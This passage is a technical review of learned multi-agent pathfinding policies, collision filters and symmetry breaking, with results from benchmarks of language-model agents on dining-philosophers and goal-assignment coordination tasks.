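The network in *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Suzuki and Okumura, 2026) takes a typical input, a square of 11 by 11 cells centered on the agent and encoded in four layers. Three layers mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of the goal. The fourth gives each cell's distance to the goal relative to the agent's own cell. These distances come from the full map, so the input shows the way to the goal but not the traffic outside the square.

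Researchers usually train such a network to imitate a planner. They use a planner such as LaCAM to solve thousands of practice instances, then pair each agent's view o at each step with the planner's move a\* for that agent. Training adjusts the network π to minimize the average of −log π(a\* | o). This quantity is 0 when the network gives the planner's move a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

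A good planner rarely gets its agents into a jam, so a policy trained to imitate it has few examples of how to get out of one. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) therefore pause training regularly to run the unfinished network on 500 practice instances. Whenever the network fails, they run the planner from the agents' final positions and add its solution to the training data.

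In reinforcement learning, the network tries moves and learns from rewards. In *PC2P*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) subtract 0.075 from an agent's reward for every step it spends away from its goal and 0.5 for a collision, and add 3 for finishing. Their training starts with one agent on a 10-by-10 grid and works up to 16 agents on a 40-by-40 grid.

Many recent systems are trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In Suzuki and Okumura's second stage, all agents receive the same reward, based on how the whole group does. If all agents reach their goals in T steps, within a limit of Tₘₐₓ, each receives 1 + η(1 − T/Tₘₐₓ). Otherwise, each receives −1 + ηq, where q is the fraction of agents at their goals at the end and η is a fixed weight. An agent that steps aside therefore gets the same reward as the agent it let through, even if it arrives later, whereas PC2P's rewards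 penalize it for its own extra steps.

Some networks also exchange messages. In LC-MAPF, the system from *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, each agent receives messages from up to twelve neighbours four times before every move. Twelve is the number of cells from which another agent could collide with it in the next step. Each message is a list of 96 numbers with no preassigned meaning. Training adjusts the messages only to help the receivers choose the planner's moves.

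### From PRIMAL to the systems of 2026

Sartoretti and colleagues started this line of work in 2019 with PRIMAL, which combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a planner. Its agents knew one another's goals but did not otherwise communicate. *MAPF-GPT* (2024) relied on imitation alone. It trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on about a billion pairs of agents' views and moves. The largest version has 85 million parameters. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a successor, MAPF-GPT-DDG, which performs about as well as that version with 2 million parameters because it received extra training on situations the policy handled poorly.

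Researchers now compare such policies on POGEMA, a benchmark with small random maps and mazes, a warehouse, and pieces of city maps. A run succeeds if all agents are at their goals within a step limit, which is 256 on the city maps and 128 elsewhere. The policy with the strongest results is DMM. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside LC-MAPF. The next table gives the success rates with the largest groups, over 128 instances each and without help from a planner.

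| Map | Agents | LC-MAPF | DMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 33 × 46 cells | 192 | 93.8% | 100% |
| City maps, 64 × 64 cells | 256 | 80.5% | 92.2% |

DMM's plans were also nearly as efficient as those of LaCAM\*, which has full information. On the instances DMM solved, its median flowtime was 0.6 to 10.2 percent higher than LaCAM\*'s, depending on the kind of map.

The leading search-based planners are no longer consistently better than learned policies, though Jain and colleagues wrote a year earlier that they were. Vyaltsev and colleagues ran six methods on 1,600 instances from a standard collection of maps, using the largest available number of agents for each, from 32 to 8,000.

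| Method | How it works | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| DMM, 3 million parameters | Learned policy with a collision filter | 1,598 |
| DMM, 0.8 million parameters | Learned policy with a collision filter | 1,593 |
| HMAGAT | Learned policy with a collision filter | 1,576 |
| LG-LaCAM | Search through configurations | 1,569 |
| LaGAT | Learned policy inside LaCAM | 1,543 |
| MAPF-LNS2 | Repeated replanning of conflicting paths | 1,411 |

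The last three methods had a limit of 600 seconds per instance, while the learned policies had a limit of 5,000 movement steps and no time limit. Speed doesn't seem to explain the result, though, since the smaller DMM network had the lowest median running time of all, at 2.3 seconds. Vyaltsev and colleagues also left out one maze that no method had solved in preliminary tests.

### What goes wrong, and how often

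A success rate counts a run as a failure unless every agent is at its goal at the end. In one of Suzuki and Okumura's tests, their best policy moved 100,000 agents around a 512-by-512 map, and 99.7 percent of them finished at their goals. The run would still count as a failure because about 290 agents did not. The success rate also doesn't distinguish a deadlock from a livelock.

Collisions are easier to count. POGEMA blocks any move that would cause one and makes the agent wait instead. If the waiting agent is then in another's way, that agent has to wait too, so attempted collisions turn into delays. *Learning to Communicate Locally* reports the following averages for LC-MAPF on the warehouse map:

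| Agents | 32 | 64 | 96 | 128 | 160 | 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run | 5 | 25 | 79 | 227 | 487 | 1,175 |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Increasing the number of agents sixfold increases collisions 216-fold. The number of pairs rises only 37-fold, so each pair collides more often as the floor gets more crowded. Yet 160 agents finish every time, with about three collisions each. The delays from collisions seem to matter only when there is too little room or time left to make up for them.

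Success rates fall at lower agent counts where passages are narrow. In POGEMA's mazes, which are about 20 cells across, LC-MAPF solved every instance with 32 agents, 98 percent with 48 and 87 percent with 64. Obstacles can matter more than the number of agents. On a 256-by-256 map with 20 percent of its cells blocked, 5,000 agents finished in 559 steps. With 30 percent blocked, 1,000 agents finished but 2,000 didn't, though they filled less than 5 percent of the free cells. These large tests used one instance per setting, so the threshold is approximate.

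Jain and colleagues often saw agents moving back and forth between two cells. This happens when the agents always take the move with the highest probability. A network without memory gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. If the most probable move from cell a is to cell b, and the most probable move from b is back to a, the agent will keep alternating until something in its view changes. Sampling moves according to their probabilities breaks such loops by chance, but then agents also make poor moves when they aren't stuck.

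### Turning proposed moves into legal ones

The simplest fix is a collision filter, which takes the moves the agents propose and returns a joint move without conflicts. A crude filter stops one of the two agents whenever they would collide. CS-PIBT is a better filter. It uses PIBT, the rule by which agents lend one another priority, but ranks each agent's possible moves by the network's probabilities instead of by distance to the goal. An agent that can't make its first-choice move then gets its second or third choice instead of standing still.

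*Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) reports that a simple network trained in minutes and combined with CS-PIBT did far better than the learned policies of the time. The work began as an attempt to show that large-scale imitation would be enough, but a network trained on 700,000 examples, each with hundreds of agents, gave unimpressive results.

The filter still makes a large difference to the policies of 2026. Suzuki and Okumura tested several of them, including their own network, ReCAT, on 2,800 instances from six kinds of map.

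| Policy | Success without CS-PIBT | Success with CS-PIBT |
|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 37.4% | 80.1% |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 55.0% | 80.2% |
| ReCAT, 121,000 parameters | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| ReCAT, 782,000 parameters | 85.6% | 94.9% |

CS-PIBT guarantees that no step contains a collision, but it does not guarantee that agents reach their goals. The proof that PIBT brings each agent to its goal relies on the highest-priority agent getting one cell closer at every step. A network may rank some other move first, so the proof no longer applies. CS-PIBT therefore improves only average performance in getting agents to their goals.

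The filter can also worsen performance, as it did for the largest version of MAPF-GPT in the LC-MAPF tests on mazes with few agents. This is probably because MAPF-GPT takes an agent's recent moves as part of its input. When the filter replaces a move, the network receives a history unlike any in its training data. The filter also needs a central program that handles the agents in order of priority, so a group that uses it is no longer fully decentralised.

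How well agents rank their moves still matters once the filter has removed the collisions. Vyaltsev and colleagues compared the smaller DMM network with ordinary PIBT in mazes of 2,304 by 2,304 cells, with up to 1,048,576 agents. Both methods used PIBT to avoid collisions and differed mainly in how agents ranked their moves. DMM finished all 16 runs, and those with the most agents took 4.3 hours on average. PIBT finished none within 32,768 steps, and with a million agents, 11 percent were away from their goals at that point.

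In the 1,600-instance comparison, the learned policies also ran with a central program that checked for repeated configurations. If the filter proposed a configuration the group had already been in, the program barred one of the moves responsible and triggered another proposal. This breaks some livelocks, but it doesn't guarantee success either, because the program acts while the agents are already moving and can't undo a step.

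### Putting the policy inside a complete search

Jain and colleagues' system, LaGAT, does restore a guarantee, by putting a learned policy inside LaCAM, which searches through configurations and uses PIBT to generate the next one. The policy, MAGAT+, passes messages between agents within seven cells of each other and uses graph attention to learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Jain and colleagues trained it on 21,000 small instances with up to 32 agents, then for a few more hours on 1,000 instances from the target map.

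Earlier attempts to combine the two had done worse than LaCAM alone. Jain and colleagues blame this partly on small networks, which are fast enough for a search but make mistakes that send agents round in loops. They added a test that finds such agents and overrules the network for them:

1. The network ranks each agent's moves, and PIBT turns the rankings into a next configuration.
2. If the search hasn't seen this configuration before, the program compares it with earlier ones on the same route, usually going back only a step or two beyond the current one.
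3. It marks an agent that is not at its goal, is in the same cell as before, and has the same agents in the cells around it.
4. It returns to the earlier configuration and tries again from there. Marked agents now rank their moves by distance to the goal, as in ordinary PIBT, while the others still follow the network.

LaCAM already detects when the whole group returns to an earlier configuration, but not when only some of the agents do. Suppose the network keeps moving agent 1 in the four-cell junction back and forth between a and b, while a third agent walks down a long aisle elsewhere. The third agent is in a new cell each time, so every configuration is new and the search continues. The test marks agent 1 as soon as it returns to a.

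Overriding the network isn't always enough, because ordinary PIBT also gets stuck at the junction. LaCAM's constraints still have to send agent 1 into d.

LaCAM's completeness proof holds for any ranking of moves, however bad, as long as the search can reach the end of each configuration's list of constraints. The new test clears the progress made through that list each time it returns to a configuration, which could keep the search from reaching the end. But it does so only when it marks an agent it hadn't marked there before, and it never removes a mark, so with k agents this can happen at most k times per configuration. After that the search works through the list as usual, so LaGAT is complete.

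Jain and colleagues compared LaGAT with lacam3, a leading version of LaCAM, on 32 instances per setting with a 30-second limit. On a crowded map with random obstacles and the most agents, LaGAT solved 30 of the 32 instances and lacam3 solved 24. On other crowded maps, both solved nearly every instance. LaGAT took longer to find its first plan there, but that plan was better than lacam3's, and LaGAT's plan was still better after both programs had used the remaining time to improve their plans.

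They also tested the system on the most crowded maps with one part removed at a time. Removing either stage of training mainly reduced the number of instances solved, while removing the network's guidance, the search or the test for repeated positions mainly raised the solution cost. Only the full system beat lacam3 on both success and solution cost.

LaGAT offers little benefit on large, open maps, because agents there seldom need to do more than head for their goals and avoid one another. Müller found a similar pattern for deadlocks among warehouse robots. Policies trained by reinforcement learning outperformed fixed rules in complex, congested layouts, but where robots had plenty of space, the rules remained competitive because they need less computation.

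The guarantee also does not limit how long a solution takes to find. In the 1,600-instance comparison, LaGAT failed to solve 57 instances within 600 seconds and the larger DMM network failed to solve 2, although only LaGAT is complete.

### Calling a planner for a stuck group

PC2P leaves agents to their learned policy until some of them get stuck. If vᵢ(t) is agent i's cell at time t, the program treats an agent that hasn't reached its goal as deadlocked when

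vᵢ(t−1) = vᵢ(t−3) and vᵢ(t−2) = vᵢ(t−4).

Deadlock here includes both an agent that stands still and one that moves back and forth between two cells. If all the agents near a deadlocked agent are also deadlocked or already at their goals, the program cuts out a small map around them. An agent whose goal lies outside this map gets a temporary goal inside it. A conventional planner solves the small problem, and the agents then return to their learned policy.

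Li and colleagues measured the effect on random maps with 30 percent of the cells blocked, using 100 instances per setting.

| Map | Agents | Success without the planner | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80 | 128 | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| 80 × 80 | 256 | 67% | 77% |
| 120 × 120 | 256 | 95% | 99% |
| 120 × 120 | 512 | 42% | 56% |

The planner helps most in the largest groups, but it provides no guarantee. The test would miss the two agents on the five-cell ring that keep pushing each other off their goals, because their movements repeat every four steps rather than every two. It can also mistake a queue for a deadlock if the moving robot at the head of the queue is out of view. Even solving the small problem may just move the jam to the edge of the small map.

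*Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to round robots that move freely rather than from cell to cell. Each robot has a list of waypoints to its goal and a learned policy that steers it from one to the next while avoiding other robots. The program intervenes if a robot and a neighbour have both slowed down without making progress, if a robot has taken too long to reach its next waypoint, or if two robots are about to collide. It lays a grid over the area and runs Push and Rotate, the complete algorithm that lets agents trade places at a junction. The robots follow the resulting plan using the same learned policy.

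In the tests, two groups of robots had to swap sides through either a doorway or a corridor five metres long, both 1.5 metres wide.

| Passage | Robots | Learned policy alone | With Push and Rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 4 | 15.6% | 100% |
| Doorway | 6 | 48.0% | 98.4% |
| Doorway | 8 | 39.3% | 95.5% |
| Corridor | 4 | 8.8% | 100% |
| Corridor | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Corridor | 8 | 0% | 100% |

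The exact figures are uncertain. Wang and colleagues report running 100 trials per setting, but most of the percentages between 0 and 100 can't come from exactly 100 trials. The gap between the two columns is too large for this to change the conclusion.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the small problem has a solution and every connected part of its grid has at least two empty cells, each robot in the group will get past at least one more waypoint. The group may get stuck again further on, so the proof doesn't guarantee that every robot will reach its goal. The small problem may have no solution even though the full one does. For instance, if the grid around two robots at the junction left out cell d, Push and Rotate would have no way to let them pass. The proof also assumes that the learned policy can follow the plan, even if robots outside the group are in the way.

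### Missing information or missing search

The remaining failures may occur because agents see too little, or because they choose one move at a time without working out where it leads.

The message tests seem to support the first. When half of LC-MAPF's messages were replaced with random numbers, its success with 64 agents on random maps fell from 98 to 77 percent, and collisions nearly quadrupled. With one round of messages instead of four, it solved no warehouse instance, even with 32 agents. But the network had learned to rely on four rounds of meaningful messages, so these tests don't show that a network trained without messages would do as badly. MAPF-GPT, which has no messages, does much better.

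PC2P's tests are fairer in this respect because Li and colleagues retrained the network each time they replaced its message system. On the 120-by-120 map with 512 agents, switching to the best of three older message systems reduced success from 56 to 21 percent. Removing the layers that indicate which moves lead away from crowds reduced it to 18 percent, while removing the planner reduced it only to 42 percent. The crowding layers mostly summarise what is already in the agent's view, so their value suggests that the network had trouble using the information it had.

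The ReCAT results support the same conclusion. The small and large versions have the same view and exchange messages over the same distance. The large one has more than six times as many parameters and went through two further stages of training. Its success rate with the filter was 94.9 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for the small one. So most of the small version's failures did not come from a narrow view or a lack of search.

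It is harder to test whether agents get stuck because they lack search. Handing a stuck group to a planner nearly always frees it, but the planner can also see every agent in the group and knows where each is going. This repair adds both information and search, so we can't tell from its success which was missing. DMM shows that a group can do very well without exploring alternatives in advance, at least with a filter and a rule against repeated configurations.

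Vyaltsev and colleagues offer a more precise account. They measure how far the agents' joint behaviour is from that of the planner they imitate, and prove that this gap is the sum of three parts:

gap = TC(A | X) + Σᵤ I(Aᵤ; X₋ᵤ | Xᵤ) + learning error.

Here A is the planner's joint move, Aᵤ is agent u's part of it, Xᵤ is what agent u knows, X₋ᵤ is what the others know, and X is what all the agents know together. The middle part is missing information, which is how much the others' knowledge would help to predict agent u's correct move. Better training could remove the learning error. There is no part for search because the planner has already done it, and a perfect copy of the planner wouldn't need to search.

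Neither explanation covers the total correlation, TC(A | X), which measures how strongly the agents' correct moves depend on one another even when every agent knows everything. It matters whenever the planner has several equally good joint moves and the agents draw their moves separately.

Vyaltsev and colleagues demonstrate this in a corridor with one side cell, where two agents have to change places, as in the four-cell junction. At one point either agent can go while the other waits. If the planner picks each option half the time, a perfectly trained network gives each agent a probability of one half of going. Independent draws then produce four outcomes, each with probability 1/4. In two of them one agent goes and the other waits, in one they collide, and in one they both wait. The total correlation here is log 2, or one bit, which is just enough information to specify which agent goes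 first.

About 50 percent of the joint moves made by LC-MAPF, MAGAT+ and HMAGAT, all trained on this corridor alone, were valid, almost exactly as predicted. Messages didn't help, because the agents exchanged them before making their random choices and so couldn't learn what the others had chosen.

In DMM, agents share their random choices with their neighbours before they move. Each agent starts with a random preference among its five moves and sends it to its neighbours. It then draws a tentative move based on their preferences, shifts its own preference towards that move, and sends the updated preference. After four rounds, it makes the move it prefers. In the corridor, 94.8 percent of joint moves were valid with four rounds and 99.9 percent with twelve.

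The exchange works only if the agents learn to take one another's preferences into account. During training, Vyaltsev and colleagues often replaced an agent's tentative move with the planner's, so that its neighbours received useful signals. When they phased this out completely, the agents still exchanged preferences, but the share of valid moves fell back to about 50 percent.

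## Identical agents and the need to break symmetry

Agents that choose their moves at random get past each other at least some of the time, as the trained networks in the corridor did. Identical agents that never choose at random can do worse, and a short proof shows that they always fail at the four-cell junction.

### The mirror argument

Reflecting the junction so that a and c swap places while b and d stay fixed leaves the map unchanged but turns agent 1's task into agent 2's. If both agents follow the same deterministic rule, act at the same moment, exchange no messages and have mirrored views, each sees itself in a side cell with the other agent standing on its goal.

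The same rule applied to the same view gives the same choice, so in the first step either both agents wait or both claim b. If both wait, nothing changes. If both claim b, they collide, or a collision filter keeps them in place. They may remember the attempt, but their memories are mirror images too, so they make the same choice as each other in every later step.

Agents that always do the same thing are always in mirrored cells, so the only configurations open to them are (a, c), (c, a), (b, b) and (d, d). The start is (a, c) and the goal is (c, a), but no single step leads from one to the other, and (b, b) and (d, d) are collisions. Every plan that works passes through a configuration such as (b, c), with one agent in the centre and the other outside it, and these agents can never reach one.

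The proof holds however clever the agents are. Even if they know the map, both four-step plans, and that they are identical, they will still choose the same role. Messages don't help by themselves, because both agents would send the same message at the same moment. The agents need some difference that both can recognise. If they share a compass, for example, the rule "whoever starts in the west goes first" solves the problem. The starting priorities in PIBT also break the symmetry, because no two agents have the same one.

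A shared sense of direction isn't always enough to break symmetry. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two robots start in a middle zone with a charging bay on each side. Both can tell left from right, but they stand in the same place and see the same things, so if they are identical, they go to the same bay.

Tossing coins also breaks the symmetry. Suppose each agent at the junction claims b with probability p, and a filter turns collisions into waits. On each attempt, exactly one agent enters b with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. Once one agent is in b, the two are in different situations, and a fixed rule can complete the plan in three more steps. With p = 1/2, getting one agent into b takes two attempts on average, so the average makespan is 5, one more than the best possible. The chance that they are still stuck after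 ten attempts is 1 in 1,024.

The same limit applies in training. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, used a game in which two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Agents that shared one network succeeded about half the time, no better than chance. Agents trained to each draw a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcast it to set their order succeeded every time. Adding ordinary random noise inside the network did not achieve the same effect, and in a combat game it reduced the win rate to 0 percent. The broadcast numbers give each agent a role that the others know about, whereas private noise only makes the agents differ by luck.

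### The dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers are the classic example of this problem in computer science. Philosophers sit around a circular table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A hungry philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat, can pick up only one at a time, and can't take a fork that a neighbour is holding. If they all pick up their left forks and wait for their right ones, nobody ever eats, and all four of Coffman's conditions for deadlock hold. The forks are like cells in path finding, except that a philosopher can put a fork down and hold nothing.

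In *On the Advantages of Free Choice* (1981), Lehmann and Rabin asked whether the philosophers could avoid this while all following the same instructions. They assumed that the philosophers are identical and start in the same state, that there is no central memory or referee, and that only the two philosophers next to a fork can check or use it. Under these assumptions, they proved that no deterministic instructions can guarantee that anyone eats.

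Their proof resembles the mirror argument, with a rotation of the table in place of a reflection. Suppose that in each round the philosophers take one small action each, in order around the table. Suppose also that they all begin a round in the same state, and the first picks up its left fork. The second is in the same state, so it picks up its own left fork, which is also free. By the end of the round, all of them have done the same thing with the same result, and the table is symmetric again. If one philosopher ever held two forks at the end of a round, all of them would, and there aren't enough forks for that, so nobody ever eats.

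Taking turns doesn't always break symmetry by itself, since the philosophers in this proof take turns and still remain symmetric. Each action involves only one fork, and a philosopher can't tell from that action who has already acted.

Lehmann and Rabin then gave the philosophers a coin. A hungry philosopher does the following:

1. Toss the coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the fork on that side is free, and pick it up.
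3. If the other fork is free, pick it up too, eat, and put both down.
4. Otherwise, put down the first fork and go back to step 1.

They proved that deadlock now has probability zero, even if an adversary who has seen every past toss decides who acts next, as long as everyone keeps getting turns. The proof relies on pairs of neighbours whose latest tosses point away from each other, so each will reach for the fork between them second. If both keep trying, at least one of them eats within a few tosses with probability at least 1/2. While nobody eats, everyone keeps tossing, so such pairs keep appearing, and the probability that every pair fails is zero.

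One philosopher may still starve under this algorithm while the others eat. Lehmann and Rabin added a longer version that prevents this. Progress can also be slow. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for a program that checks probabilistic systems, gives a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If every hungry philosopher acts at least once per time unit, somebody eats within 13 units with a probability of at least 1/8.

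*Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* contains the same two results for programs that need exclusive use of a single resource. Identical programs can share it safely and still make progress if they are randomised, but not if they are deterministic. This includes the case of two programs, which is close to having two agents that both need cell b.

### Language models at the table

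*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) put five copies of a language model around the table. At every time step, each copy saw its two forks and chose to take the left one, take the right one, release what it held, or wait. A copy with both forks automatically ate and then put them down. An episode lasted at most 30 steps, and each setting had 20 or 30 episodes. For comparison, another group chose its actions at random.

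| Model | Deadlock, all acting at once | Meals per step, all acting at once | Deadlock, acting one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 0.455 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 0.437 | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.146 | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0.303 | 0% |

When all five acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random choice did, although the samples are too small to show that GPT-5.2 differs from random choice. Three of the models still produced more meals than the random group.

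Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept the worst performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed its circumstances.

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5.0% | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85.0% | 0.146 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5.0% | 0.585 |
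| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.275 |
| A rule about which fork to take first | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 1.111 |

Under the fork rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, odd-numbered philosophers take the left first, and nobody reaches for a second fork before holding the first. At a table for five, two pairs of neighbours therefore reach first for the fork they share. At least one philosopher in each pair is always without a fork, so the five can never all be holding one fork each.

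One round of messages probably fails because all the agents speak at once. If all five announce that they will take the left fork, none of them can send another message before acting. With more rounds, they can respond to each other's plans. Identical deterministic agents would keep sending identical messages, but these copies had different names, and language models normally choose their words partly at random. Three rounds were apparently enough for these small differences to lead the agents into different roles.

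### How much the protocol explains

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol around the model, not the model's capability, determines whether it coordinates or deadlocks. The protocol clearly made a large difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but five models under the same protocol ranged from 25 to 90 percent, so the model matters too. The tests of longer discussions, memory and different instructions used only Gemini, with 20 episodes each. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 percent.

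Their definition of deadlock also covers much more than agents that never move again. An episode counts as a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and nobody holds two, even though any philosopher could release a fork in the next step. Lehmann and Rabin's randomised philosophers provably don't deadlock, but they would sometimes meet this definition. If five of them tossed their coins together, all would choose the same side with probability 1/16, and the episode would count as a deadlock before they could put their forks down.

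The paper is unclear about when a timeout counts as a deadlock. In one passage, an episode also counts as a deadlock if time runs out before every philosopher has eaten a target number of meals. Elsewhere, the paper describes a timeout as an episode without progress. The results for GPT-5.2 don't fit the first definition. When copies of the model acted one at a time, the deadlock rate was 0, even though the group averaged about 3.5 meals per episode, too few for all five philosophers to have eaten in every episode.

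The result for ten philosophers may reflect this definition more than better coordination. A deadlock requires everyone at the table to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely at a larger table. As a rough check, suppose that each of the 30 steps carries the same independent risk of deadlock. A 90 percent deadlock rate then means a risk of about 7.4 percent per step. Doubling the number of philosophers who must all hold one fork at the same moment squares this risk, to about 0.5 percent per step or 15 percent per episode. The observed rate was 10 percent, so better coordination isn't needed to explain it. Meals per philosopher did nearly quadruple, however.

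Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60 percent of episodes and Grok 4.1 in 25 percent, even though acting one at a time should have made the task easier. Unlike Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers, these agents saw both of their forks before each action, so one that acted later could notice what a neighbour had just taken. In Claude's failed episodes, about 36 percent of all actions were waits. Agents also reached for forks that weren't free, and none of them released a fork. Excessive caution can therefore leave a group stuck even when it has a way to break the symmetry.

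The impossibility theorem doesn't force any of these failures. The copies had different names, ties over a fork went to the lowest-numbered philosopher, and the models didn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. The copies could have used any of these differences to break the symmetry, but they often didn't.

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found fewer deadlocks for some of them but not all. Five philosophers acted one at a time in a shuffled order for five rounds, with 30 episodes per model. A state counted as a deadlock only if every philosopher held exactly one fork. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10 percent of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53.3 percent. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the turns, the instructions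 and the definition of deadlock all changed.

The follow-up also shows that agents can rarely deadlock and still accomplish nothing. Philosophers run by Mistral-Small 24B, an open model, deadlocked in only 16.7 percent of episodes but never ate a meal. A meal takes three turns in this version, so five rounds allow each philosopher at most one meal, or five in total. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 2.6 of those five meals, and GPT-5.4 about 1.4.

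### Naming a winner

Identical models do much better when they all have to give the same answer. Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, tested this with two to six robots and as many goals on a 20-by-20 grid. Each robot had its own copy of a language model, which ranked the goals. The robots exchanged rankings once. If two or more chose the same goal, each copy separately named the robot that should have it. If all the copies named the same robot, it got the goal and the others turned to their next choices. Otherwise, they waited a step and tried once more, and a random draw decided if they still disagreed.

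In one example, robot R1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while R2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both want G. If R1 gets it, R2 needs 8 steps to reach H, so the makespan is 8. If R2 gets it, R1 needs 5 steps to reach H, so the makespan is only 5. The models saw these distances along with a common score for each possible pair of answers:

| | R2 names R1 | R2 names R2 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 names R1 | −8 | −10 |
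| R1 names R2 | −11 | −5 |

The scores are negative makespans, with a penalty if the robots disagree. Both robots do best if both answer "R2". R2 then goes to G and R1 gives way, so the copies act differently even though they only have to agree on a name.

Each philosopher in DPBench had to choose its own action, and the group got stuck when all of them chose the same one. The mirror argument doesn't apply to the robots here, because the labels R1 and R2 mean the same thing to both robots and their costs differ. Likewise, two agents at the junction that both answered "agent 1 goes first" would take different roles.

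The seven models ran 500 trials each and produced 8,511 conflicts, 82 percent of which involved only two robots. For comparison, Sinishaw and colleagues repeated every trial with the same goal rankings but gave each disputed goal to the lowest-numbered robot.

| Model | Agreement at the first attempt | Failed trials, fixed rule | Failed trials, models decide | Mean makespan, fixed rule | Mean makespan, models decide |
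|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 3 | 0 | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 4 | 0 | 14.37 | 13.74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 9 | 0 | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 7 | 1 | 16.21 | 14.77 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 8 | 4 | 15.26 | 14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 5 | 4 | 18.16 | 17.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 1 | 0 | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The total number of trials that failed by reaching the 100-step limit fell from 37 to 9. Both Gemma models came close to the 13.17 steps that the best possible assignment of goals would have taken on average.

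High agreement is not very surprising here, because Sinishaw and colleagues set the models to give their most probable answer instead of sampling one, and the prompts in a conflict differed only in which robot the model was answering for. If the prompts had been identical, the copies would have agreed nearly every time. Two robots that named a winner at random would agree half the time, so Llama 3.1's 60.6 percent agreement isn't far above chance.

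The drop in failures isn't evidence of better agreement either, since a fixed rule always produces agreement. The rule's weakness is that it ignores distances, and in the example it would give G to R1. A short program that compared the makespans and gave the goal to the robot with the best result would also produce agreement every time, but the study doesn't include one for comparison. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, supplied the distances and moved the robots one cell at a time, so the models didn't plan any movement.

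### Focal points

Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that focal points may explain the agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this term for a solution that stands out to everyone, so people can settle on it without talking. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who win a prize if they pick the same number from 1 to 100. Every number is equally good, yet people often pick 1, 50 or 100. In the robots' conflicts, the lowest makespan usually stands out. If two options tie, the first name on a list might be the focal point instead.

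Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models questions of this kind from experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family agreed with one another more than mixed groups did.

More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled the options. Picking the first option works as a focal point only if all the agents see the list in the same order, since otherwise they could choose different things.

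### When agents have to differ

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at McGill University, compared the two kinds of problem directly. The researchers had two copies of a model play a single round of a game without communicating, and told each that the other was the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, −1 is the worst, and 0 is a baseline from game theory for players who can't coordinate. Most of the 13 models scored above 0 in games that reward matching. Several open models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

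Two commercial models largely avoided this failure to differ, even without messages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four of the seven types of game, including the one that requires different actions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash beat the baseline in nearly all of them. Two copies that chose between two actions with identical probabilities would differ at most half the time, so scores this high suggest that the copies found some difference to use, perhaps which of them was player 1.

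Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, work out the limits for any number of agents. Suppose N agents each choose one of K targets independently, using the same probabilities. The chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K),

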